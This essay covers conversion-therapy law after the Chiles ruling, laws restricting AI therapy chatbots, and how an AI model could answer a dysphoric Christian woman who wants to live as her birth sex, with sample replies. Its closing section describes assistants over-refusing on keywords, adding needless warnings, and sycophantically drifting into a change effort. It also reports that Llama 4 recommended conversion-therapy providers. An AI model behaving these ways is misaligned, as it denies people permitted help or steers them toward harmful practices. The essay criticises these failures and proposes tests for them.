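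The appeals court returned the case to the trial court on 27 May. One of its three judges, Harris Hartz, objected that the delay was pointless because any scientific evidence that could save the law would already have emerged. On 2 June a trial judge approved an injunction that both sides had agreed on, as reported in Colorado Politics' *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor after SCOTUS rules* (2026). The injunction stops the state from enforcing the 2019 law against Chiles's talk-only counselling until the case ends.

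By then the Colorado General Assembly had passed a replacement, *House Bill 26-1322*, which has been in force since 1 July. It redefines conversion therapy as a licensed provider's attempt to direct a patient towards any "predetermined" orientation or gender identity. The definition also covers attempts to reduce attraction to people of a particular sex. It would now apply to a therapist who pushed a dysphoric girl to identify as a boy, and to one who pushed her to stop identifying as one.

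The Act exempts counselling about a patient's "sexual behaviors, practices, or relationships", provided the therapist isn't steering the patient towards an orientation or identity. This exemption comes close to writing the distinction between sexual behaviour and orientation into law.

The Act has no matching exemption for clothes, names or manner. A court might infer that lawmakers meant to protect help with sexual behaviour but not help with gender expression. But the old definition named gender expression and the new one doesn't, so lawmakers may have thought no exemption was needed. The second reading seems better, because the ban now depends on whether the therapist seeks a particular identity. If Anna's therapist helps her choose a skirt and leaves open how she feels about her gender, the therapist isn't directing her towards any identity.

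The word "predetermined" in the new Act may cause disputes. Chiles says she has no predetermined goals, so she could argue that the Act doesn't cover her. The Act doesn't specify whether an outcome counts as predetermined when the client chose it.

The new Act doesn't extend the ban to adults, but its provisions on lawsuits apply to anyone a licensed therapist has injured through a change effort. An adult like Anna could therefore sue at any time in the therapist's life or her own, though only on existing grounds, such as malpractice.

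Supporters call the new wording viewpoint-neutral (NCLR, *Colorado immediately integrates U.S. Supreme Court guidance to preserve ban*, 2026). Critics say it is still unconstitutional because it could penalise therapists for sincere religious beliefs (Colorado Politics, *Gov. Polis signs law allowing ‘conversion therapy’ recipients to sue providers*, 2026). Kagan's opinion gives the state some reason to think the wording could survive a challenge, but only one other justice joined it, and Jackson doubted that rules about good care can ever be neutral.

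Courts elsewhere have begun to apply the ruling. Gryboski (2026) reported in July that a federal appeals court had revived two counsellors' challenge to local bans in and around Kansas City (*Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*). Law360's *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened* reports that a federal judge also partly revived a family therapist's challenge to Washington State's ban.

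### Whether a conversion ban covers software

Both versions of Colorado's ban apply only to people who hold a state credential, which an AI assistant does not have. Colorado's lawyer conceded in the Supreme Court that "life coaches" and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. Software should be able to give it lawfully too, at least under this ban.

The Canadian, Australian and New Zealand laws apply to people without licences, so they are more likely to matter for an AI assistant. Their definitions seem to assume a human helper, and applying them to an assistant means considering each key term separately.

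An AI assistant isn't a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it. The company behind it usually is, so the practical question is whether that company did what the law prohibits.

An assistant that anyone can use is a service in the ordinary sense, but Canada's definition covers only a practice, treatment or service designed for certain purposes, such as repressing someone's gender expression. A company that built an assistant for emails, recipes and computer code didn't design it for that, even if one conversation helped Anna hide her gender expression. Laws in New Zealand and New South Wales also cover sustained efforts, which might include six months of daily coaching but not a single answer about what to wear to a wedding.

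Victoria's law covers conduct directed at a person. A reply that draws on what Anna has said about her body, her church and her bad days is clearly directed at her, unlike a web page about modest dress, which isn't directed at any particular reader.

Victoria's law also requires a purpose of changing or suppressing someone's identity. Courts would probably look at the purpose of the people who built or ran the assistant. A developer that only wants its product to answer questions doesn't have that purpose. Its position would be weaker if users had complained that the assistant was running conversion programmes and the developer had done nothing, since some of the criminal offences cover recklessness or negligence about harm.

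Liability would therefore depend heavily on who chose the aim:

| Arrangement | Who is most exposed under the broader laws | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anna asks a general assistant for help | The company that offers it, though the risk looks low | It built the product for general use and has no aim for her gender. |
| A ministry instructs a chatbot to make dysphoric members live as their birth sex | The ministry | It chose the aim and offers the service. |
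| A developer builds and sells an app for that purpose | The developer | It designed the service for a prohibited aim. In Canada, advertising the app could be a separate offence. |
| A psychologist gives Anna exercises that an assistant wrote | The psychologist | Using software to write the exercises doesn't make them someone else's treatment. |

The company that supplied the ministry's underlying model would be harder to blame, unless it knew about the instructions or helped to write them.

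Courts could read these laws differently. Victoria has had no prosecutions, so AI companies are as uncertain as pastors about what its law covers. If an American state extended its ban to software, a company would probably cite *Chiles*. But Gorsuch wrote about people's right to speak, and the Court had no reason to consider whether a program's output is its developer's speech.

### Laws on AI therapy

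Several American states have passed laws aimed at software that acts as a therapist. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, bars any person or organization from offering therapy to the public, expressly including therapy through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Helping Anna choose a skirt hardly fits that definition. A plan for managing her panic attacks before church might, and a weekly programme for her dysphoria almost certainly would. The risks are reversed under conversion-practice laws, where help with coping is usually the safest kind and coaching in feminine dress the riskiest. A company that wanted to avoid all legal risk could end up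 helping Anna with neither coping nor dress.

Illinois exempts religious counselling, but only when clergy, pastoral counsellors or other religious leaders provide it as part of their duties. Anna's pastor can comfort her, but a chatbot that imitates a pastor probably can't claim the exemption. The peer support exemption doesn't fit either, since it requires lived experience of mental illness or recovery. A general assistant has a better argument under the exemption for publicly available self-help and educational materials that don't claim to be therapy. It's unclear whether a long, personal conversation counts as "materials".

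The Act also bars therapists from letting AI talk to clients therapeutically and requires them to review any treatment plan it drafts. So Anna's psychologist in Chicago could use an assistant to draft coping exercises, but would have to check them before passing them on.

Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), joining Illinois and Nevada. The laws differ in what they regulate:

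- **The service itself.** Maine allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Nevada bars AI from tasks reserved for licensed professionals, such as diagnosis, as described in Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, which opposes the law. Colorado has prohibited AI therapy chatbots since 12 August.
- **How a product presents itself.** Nebraska's law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, and prohibits it from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care. Tennessee bans advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, according to the website Dear Hueman (2026).

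Tennessee's law covers anyone who "develops or deploys" such a system, so neither a ministry nor the company that built its chatbot could avoid responsibility by pointing to the other. An assistant that tells Anna plainly that it isn't a therapist should have little trouble there or in Nebraska. In Illinois, a disclaimer may not be enough if the assistant then provides what is in substance therapy. Aldhalimi, who compared the laws of Illinois, Utah, New York and Nevada, calls them fragmented.

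These laws also look easier to defend under *Chiles* than Colorado's 2019 ban did. Illinois prohibits unlicensed AI therapy whether it encourages or discourages transition, and Gorsuch accepted that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications. But Illinois still defines therapy partly by what someone says, which might lead a court to consider the question Kagan left open.

### What is lawful and what is right

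The First Amendment restricts governments, so it doesn't oblige an AI company to provide every kind of help. The majority in *Chiles* didn't find that conversion therapy works, and Gorsuch acknowledged that protected speech can be misguided.

Jackson wrote that conversion therapy treats who people are as something to fix and gives them a goal they can't reach. Software could do both without breaking any law about licensed counsellors. If an assistant promised Anna that a year of practice would make her feel female, no licensing board could discipline it, but she would be just as misled as if a psychologist had said it. The lack of a regulator is a reason for the company to be more careful about what its assistant promises.

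A prohibition doesn't settle the moral question either. Canada's definition may cover a programme that coaches Anna in feminine dress, but it doesn't follow that helping her would hurt her or disrespect her choice. The company still has to obey the law where Anna lives. If the assistant must therefore withhold help it would otherwise give, it should tell her that the law is the reason, so that she doesn't mistake the refusal for a judgement on her faith.

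## Answering the request step by step

Where the law allows an assistant to help Anna, its developer still has to decide how it should answer. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Both companies want their models to respect a person's decisions and care about her wellbeing, but these aims could conflict in Anna's case.

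### What the developers have published

OpenAI last revised its document, the Model Spec, on 18 August 2026, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by rules it can vary between products, instructions from developers who build on its models, users' requests, and guidelines that context can override. The fixed rules mostly forbid things like catastrophic harm, direct physical harm and breaking the law, so in most places a model that followed the document would help Anna choose clothes.

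OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want its models to obey only the instructions they consider good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its example, someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a good reply provides the plan without first asking the person to justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, Anna shouldn't have to defend her faith before she gets help with a skirt.

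In October 2025, OpenAI added a fixed wellbeing rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, so the assistant shouldn't become the only one who knows about Anna's dysphoria. The August 2026 revision of its rules clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If Anna writes that a year of wearing dresses will cure her, the assistant should question that before it helps her plan the year.

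The product Anna uses also matters. If a ministry built a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the ministry's instructions would outrank Anna's. OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT, but it only encourages outside developers to make similar commitments. It does prohibit using its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy, whoever builds the product.

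Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. It also tells Claude not to add excessive warnings or moralise at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

### Meta's Llama 4 and conversion therapy

GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, argues that neutrality is no longer good enough. Its June 2026 report, *Build for Everyone*, includes a case study of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. When GLAAD asked about "unwanted same-sex attraction", the model suggested that some people explore conversion therapy. It called the practice controversial but also recommended several providers, according to The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy*. Meta had just announced that it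 wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of contentious issues. GLAAD called the result "both-sidesism" and pointed out that Meta's policies prohibit content promoting conversion therapy.

GLAAD's criticism is right about conversion therapy, because whether a therapy changes attraction is a question of evidence, and saying the subject is controversial doesn't answer it. But that doesn't mean an assistant must take sides on whether gay sex is a sin. In Anna's case, an assistant can likewise stay neutral about whether God wants her to live as a woman and still tell her plainly that it knows of no reliable way to make her feel like one.

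GLAAD also notes that promoters use phrases such as "unwanted same-sex attraction" to disguise conversion therapy, and that struggling LGBTQ people often type the same phrases. An assistant therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether someone is promoting conversion therapy or looking for help.

The case study covered only orientation and one model, and it is well over a year old. There seems to be no published test of how current models answer a dysphoric believer who wants to live as her birth sex. Lilla Vicsek and colleagues, whose work GLAAD cites, put homophobic statements to two older chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard. They found that the answers were more or less supportive of LGBTQ people depending on the country and religion mentioned in the prompt. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer should check whether the word "evangelical" changes the answer Anna gets.

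Published rules aren't evidence of what a model does, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how closely they follow it. The tests are meant to cover as much of the document as possible with few examples, so good results would be weak evidence of how a model would handle an unusual request like Anna's.

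### A procedure for the assistant

An assistant could handle Anna's request in six steps:

1. Establish what she is asking for.
2. Check that the wish is her own.
3. State the relevant medical facts once.
4. Help with the conduct she has chosen.
5. Promise no change in her gender identity.
6. Leave her room to reconsider.

The assistant can cover the steps in fewer than six messages, and it can skip some of them for many requests. If Anna only asks where to buy a long denim skirt, the assistant should tell her. The full procedure is for someone who mentions dysphoria and asks for help with a way of life.

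The assistant can usually tell with one or two questions whether she wants help with her conduct or wants to change her identity. The most useful question is what she would count as success. The assistant should offer something practical in the same message, so that she doesn't feel she has to pass an interview first.

**Medical facts.** Three or four sentences on treatment are enough for Anna to make an informed choice. The assistant should return to the subject only if she asks, her health changes or she proposes something with a different risk. This is harder when a conversation grows too long, because ChatGPT may drop the older parts, as OpenAI explains. An assistant that can no longer see what it told her in March could ask whether they have already discussed treatment.

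**Practical help.** Good advice depends on what Anna finds hard. If her chest bothers her most, she may be more comfortable in a loose, heavy shirt than in a fitted blouse. If she hates people commenting on her appearance, she could start with women's jeans and plain shoes, which nobody at church is likely to mention.

An assistant can give false hope without meaning to. "It gets easier" sounds kind, but Anna might take it to mean that the dysphoria will fade. It would be more honest to say that some days may be easier than others and that she can plan for the bad ones.

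**Reconsidering.** Anna could choose a date, perhaps three months away, to decide whether the plan is still worth keeping. If she then wants to loosen or drop it, the assistant should help her with as much effort as it put into the skirt.

### Telling commitment from shame or threat

Anna's wish is her own if she would still have it if no one were threatening her, and if it doesn't rest mainly on self-contempt. A person with a settled commitment can usually give reasons she accepts and say what she will lose by following the plan, and she often disagrees with her church about something. If Anna says she'll wear women's clothes but thinks her pastor's views on short hair are silly, she has probably thought about the rule for herself.

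Someone under threat tends to write about what other people will do to her, while someone driven by shame writes about what she is. Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which concerns something a person did, from shame, which concerns the whole person. "I shouldn't have lied to my sister" expresses guilt, and "I'm disgusting" expresses shame.

An assistant has only Anna's words to go on, but they can give it some clues:

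| What Anna might write | What it could mean | What the assistant could ask |
|---|---|---|
| "I've believed this for years, and I still do." | A lasting commitment | Nothing |
| "The elders have given me until Easter." | An ultimatum | "What happens if you aren't ready by Easter?" |
| "My parents will stop paying my rent." | Dependence on people who want a particular answer | "If the rent were safe, what would you want to do?" |
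| "I'm a freak and I want to be normal." | Shame | "Would you still want this if you thought better of yourself?" |
| "I'm a sinner like everyone else." | Ordinary church language | Nothing |
| "Don't tell me about other options." | Pressure, or tiredness after years of arguments | "Have you already looked into them?" |

Fear of hell is harder to classify. An elder who threatens to expel Anna is putting pressure on her, but her belief that God judges how people live is part of her religion. An assistant that treated that belief as coercion would have to treat the beliefs of many Christians and Muslims the same way. But if she is so frightened that she can't sleep, she needs help with the fear whatever she decides about her clothes. The assistant could suggest that she talk to her clinician, or to a minister she trusts who isn't urging her towards the plan.

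Motives are often mixed. Anna could believe in the rule, worry about her mother's opinion and dislike her own body, all at the same time. The assistant only needs to know whether she would still go ahead with her plan if her mother stopped caring.

It can also misjudge her because of how she writes. A fluent paragraph about Genesis may look more like free choice than "church says so, i agree", but the writer of the short message may be just as committed, and a frightened person may have learned to write the fluent paragraph.

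General suspicion would be unfair. Suppose 100 people ask for the help Anna wants, and 20 of them are under serious pressure. The assistant watches for one sign, a mention of what the church will think. This appears in messages from 15 of the 20 and from 24 of the other 80, since churchgoers often mention their churches.

| | Under pressure | Choosing freely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention what the church will think | 15 | 24 | 39 |
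| Don't mention it | 5 | 56 | 61 |

Only 15 of the 39 people who mention it, or 38%, are under pressure. An assistant that refused all 39 would turn away 24 people who had chosen freely, and would still help five people under pressure who didn't mention it. If it asked all 39 a question instead, most of them could answer in a few seconds. These numbers are invented, but whenever free choice is common and the sign is imprecise, the sign justifies a question much more easily than a refusal.

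The assistant would also apply its suspicion unevenly. Most people get their religion partly from their families, and their politics, careers and ideas about gender partly from other people. Few assistants would ask a woman who wants to become a nun, or a man who fasts during Ramadan, to prove that nobody influenced them. If the assistant asks Anna whether anyone is pressing her, it should be equally ready to ask someone who wants to transition and mentions that his friends keep telling him to.

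If Anna says someone is threatening her, the assistant should focus on the threat. It can help her work out where else she could live, who outside the church she could talk to, and how to ask the elders for more time. It might still help her dress for Sunday, because going along with them for a week may be the safest thing she can do. But it should make clear that she is doing this to stay safe and hasn't committed herself to anything. It shouldn't build a six-month plan around a decision somebody else made.

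The assistant should ask only for what it needs. It can help her without knowing the name of her church or pastor. GLAAD cites a Stanford University study that found that leading AI companies use people's conversations to train models by default, and that some keep the conversations indefinitely.

### Declining, or helping without comment

Some people would want the assistant to decline altogether. Anna lives in a society and probably a church that stigmatise transgender people, and an assistant can't know how far this has shaped what she wants. The American Psychological Association's task force warned in 2009 that a life built on stigma was unlikely to go well. An assistant also talks to very many people, so if it is too willing to help, it could slightly increase the pressure on thousands of them.

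But even a therapist who had known Anna for ten years couldn't completely rule out stigma. If certainty were the standard, nobody could help a gay man stay celibate either. Refusing her also doesn't remove the stigma, and it may send her to someone who promises a cure. The worry about scale is more persuasive. It's a good reason for a developer to make sure its assistant never recommends this way of life to people who haven't asked about it, and to study what happens in these conversations. But it doesn't justify refusing an adult who has asked for help and explained why.

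Others think the assistant should help and say nothing else. Anna is 29, and a shop assistant wouldn't ask about her motives before finding her a skirt. She has a clinician and has probably heard the warnings already. OpenAI's tobacco example seems to support this view, since the good reply gets straight to the business plan.

This view is right about most individual requests, so the assistant shouldn't comment on a question about hemlines. It is less convincing when Anna asks for help with her whole way of life and mentions a condition that can cause severe distress. A friend helping someone train for a marathon could ask once about a heart condition she had mentioned without insulting her, and would do so.

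### Sample replies

Anna's first message explains her diagnosis and her faith and asks for help living as a woman. The assistant might reply:

> "I can help with that. Would you like to start with clothes, what people call you, getting through certain days, or something else? If it's clothes, what do you find hardest to wear? We can work around it. I'd also like to know whether you've decided on this yourself or someone is pressing you."

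She answers that she has thought about it for two years and that nobody is pressing her. She would have tried testosterone if her faith allowed it. Her cousin's wedding is in June, and she dreads wearing a dress because of her chest.

> "Thanks. I'll go over the medical side once, though you may know it already. Specialists recommend hormones for some adults with dysphoria, and in one small trial they eased depression within three months. Christians disagree about whether to accept that treatment, and it's your decision. I don't know of any reliable way to make someone stop feeling male, so parts of the wedding will probably be hard. A straight dress in a thick fabric with an open jacket over it will hide your shape. You could also tell one person there how you feel, and decide in advance when you can leave. If you change your mind about any of this, I'll help with that too."

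The second reply is already quite long. It covers treatment because she said she would have wanted it. If she had never wanted hormones, one sentence would have been enough.

**She asks to stop feeling male.** The assistant should refuse this part and explain why, but keep talking to her:

> "I won't write a programme for that, because I don't know of any method that works. People who remember others trying to change their gender identity also tend to be doing worse. I don't want you to spend a year on it and then blame yourself. I can help with the pain of feeling this way, and with how you want to live in the meantime. What's been the worst part lately?"

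The aim has changed, so the argument from celibacy no longer applies to what she wants. Her religious reason may be the same as before, and the assistant shouldn't treat her as less sincere. If she mentions a twelve-week course at her church, it can tell her what the evidence shows and suggest questions to ask, such as what the organisers promise and what happens to people who don't change. It shouldn't look up similar courses for her, because that would repeat Llama 4's mistake.

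She is 16 and writes that her parents want her to live as a girl and are reading the conversation with her.

> "Thanks for telling me. You don't have to explain your gender here or decide anything today. If you'd like, I'm happy to help you find something comfortable to wear to church. You could also talk to a doctor or a school counsellor on your own, which is a normal thing to do at 16. If your parents are reading this, it usually helps when someone your age can say how they feel without it becoming an argument."

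The assistant leaves out the question about pressure because she can't answer it safely. If she said yes, her parents would see it, and if she said no, the assistant would learn nothing. It also avoids guessing aloud at how she feels, because a guess could reveal something she hasn't told her parents.

It doesn't offer a long-term plan either. She depends on her parents for a home, so agreeing with them is weaker evidence of what she wants than it would be at 29, and the law in many places protects minors more strictly. In rules added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, OpenAI tells its models to encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults when there are credible risks. Involving her parents is awkward when they may be the source of the pressure, but the assistant can suggest a doctor or counsellor as another trusted adult. OpenAI also wants its models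 to respond to teenagers while "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults", and the assistant can help her with a skirt she chooses herself.

**She mentions suicide.** Halfway through a conversation about the wedding, Anna writes that she sometimes thinks everyone would be better off without her.

> "I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, call emergency services now, or call or text 988 if you're in the US or Canada. Is there someone who could come and be with you tonight? If there's something you've thought of using, please ask them to take it away. The wedding can wait, and I'd like to hear what's been happening."

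Her safety now comes before every other step. The assistant asks her directly whether she is thinking about suicide because her message was ambiguous, and asking doesn't put the idea in people's heads. It shouldn't tell her that she feels this way because she hasn't transitioned, or that she would feel better if she trusted God more. The first explanation might lead her to conclude that she has to choose between her faith and her life, and the second might make her think her despair is another sin. The assistant also shouldn't just give her a phone number and end the conversation.

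When she is safe, she and her clinician can look at the plan again. She might decide to wear whatever she likes for a few months, or to give up the plan. The assistant shouldn't bring up dresses again until she does.

**She has transitioned and wants to stop hormones.** In this version, Anna has taken testosterone for five years and lived as a man. She now believes she should live as a woman.

> "I can help you plan this. I suggest talking to whoever prescribes your testosterone before you stop. If you've had your ovaries removed, you'll probably need another hormone to protect your bones. If you haven't, your periods will probably come back, and you could get pregnant even before they do. Your voice will probably stay low. You don't have to settle your name, your clothes or anything else at the same time, and you can change your mind. What made you decide to do this now?"

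The medical facts are different because Anna is ending a treatment. The assistant has to ask about her body rather than infer it from the word "woman". GLAAD quotes a warning from researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute that a model that rigidly associates "woman" with a uterus could give harmful advice to a transgender woman, or to a woman who has had a hysterectomy. The same error could harm Anna if the assistant assumed her ovaries would start working again.

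Her church may press her to stop, while friends who supported her transition may press her to continue. The assistant shouldn't welcome her back to womanhood or tell her that she is really still a man. She may feel as male as she did five years ago and want to live differently anyway.

### How these conversations go wrong

An assistant that refuses outright is usually reacting to a few words. When Anna mentions dysphoria, faith and birth sex, it replies that it can't help with conversion therapy, and perhaps adds a helpline number. She didn't ask for conversion therapy, and she may conclude that it considers her religion the problem. A developer can test for this by rewording the request. If the assistant helps a woman who "wants to dress more modestly for church" but refuses when she adds that she has dysphoria, it is probably reacting to the diagnosis rather than her request.

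An assistant might argue theology with Anna in either direction, telling her that Deuteronomy 22:5 doesn't apply to modern clothes or supplying more verses to strengthen her resolve. She asked for neither. OpenAI's first draft of the Model Spec, published in 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". That seems a sensible rule for her beliefs, though the assistant should still correct factual errors, such as a belief that dresses cure dysphoria. If she asks how Christians interpret the verse, it should describe the main readings fairly, including those her church rejects.

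Reciting warnings is easier to spot, because the same paragraph about mental health appears under every answer. When Anna asks about shoes, she gets a paragraph on shoes and then one on the risks of suppressing her identity. She soon learns to skip the second paragraph, so she may miss something new in it. Repeated warnings mostly protect the company, though developers may like them because they seem safe.

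**Drift into a change effort** is the hardest failure to notice, because each reply may look harmless. In the first week Anna asks for a skirt, and the assistant helps her find one. In the second she mentions feeling calmer in it, and the assistant calls that progress. She begins reporting how female she felt each day, so the assistant suggests a score out of ten. By the second month it is writing an exercise for every evening to raise the score, although she never asked it to change her gender identity and it never decided to try.

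Chatbots are prone to this because they tend to agree with people and to continue in the direction a conversation has taken. The message in which Anna first explained what she wanted may also no longer be in the model's context. The assistant can also drift the other way, responding to a run of bad weeks by calling her "he" and suggesting that she has finally found her real self.

The clearest sign that Anna's aim has changed is a change in what counts as success. If she wanted to get through church calmly, a daily score for femaleness measures something else. Another sign is the use of words like "healing" and "breakthrough" when all she has done is wear a skirt. Every few weeks, the assistant could remind her of her original aim and ask whether it is still what she wants. OpenAI applies a similar principle to truthfulness and objectivity, defaults that it says "shouldn't quietly drift"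 and that only an explicit instruction can override. If Anna wants to change the aim, she should have to say so, and the assistant can then tell her which parts it won't help with.

A test of one message and one reply, like the one GLAAD seems to have run on Llama 4, can't detect drift. Developers would need conversations of thirty or forty messages in which a simulated Anna gradually changes how she describes what she wants. They could run the same conversations with someone who is transitioning and has enthusiastic friends, and count how often the assistant asks each person about pressure, repeats a warning or praises a change in how they feel. If Anna gets nine warnings and the other person gets one, developers should find out why.
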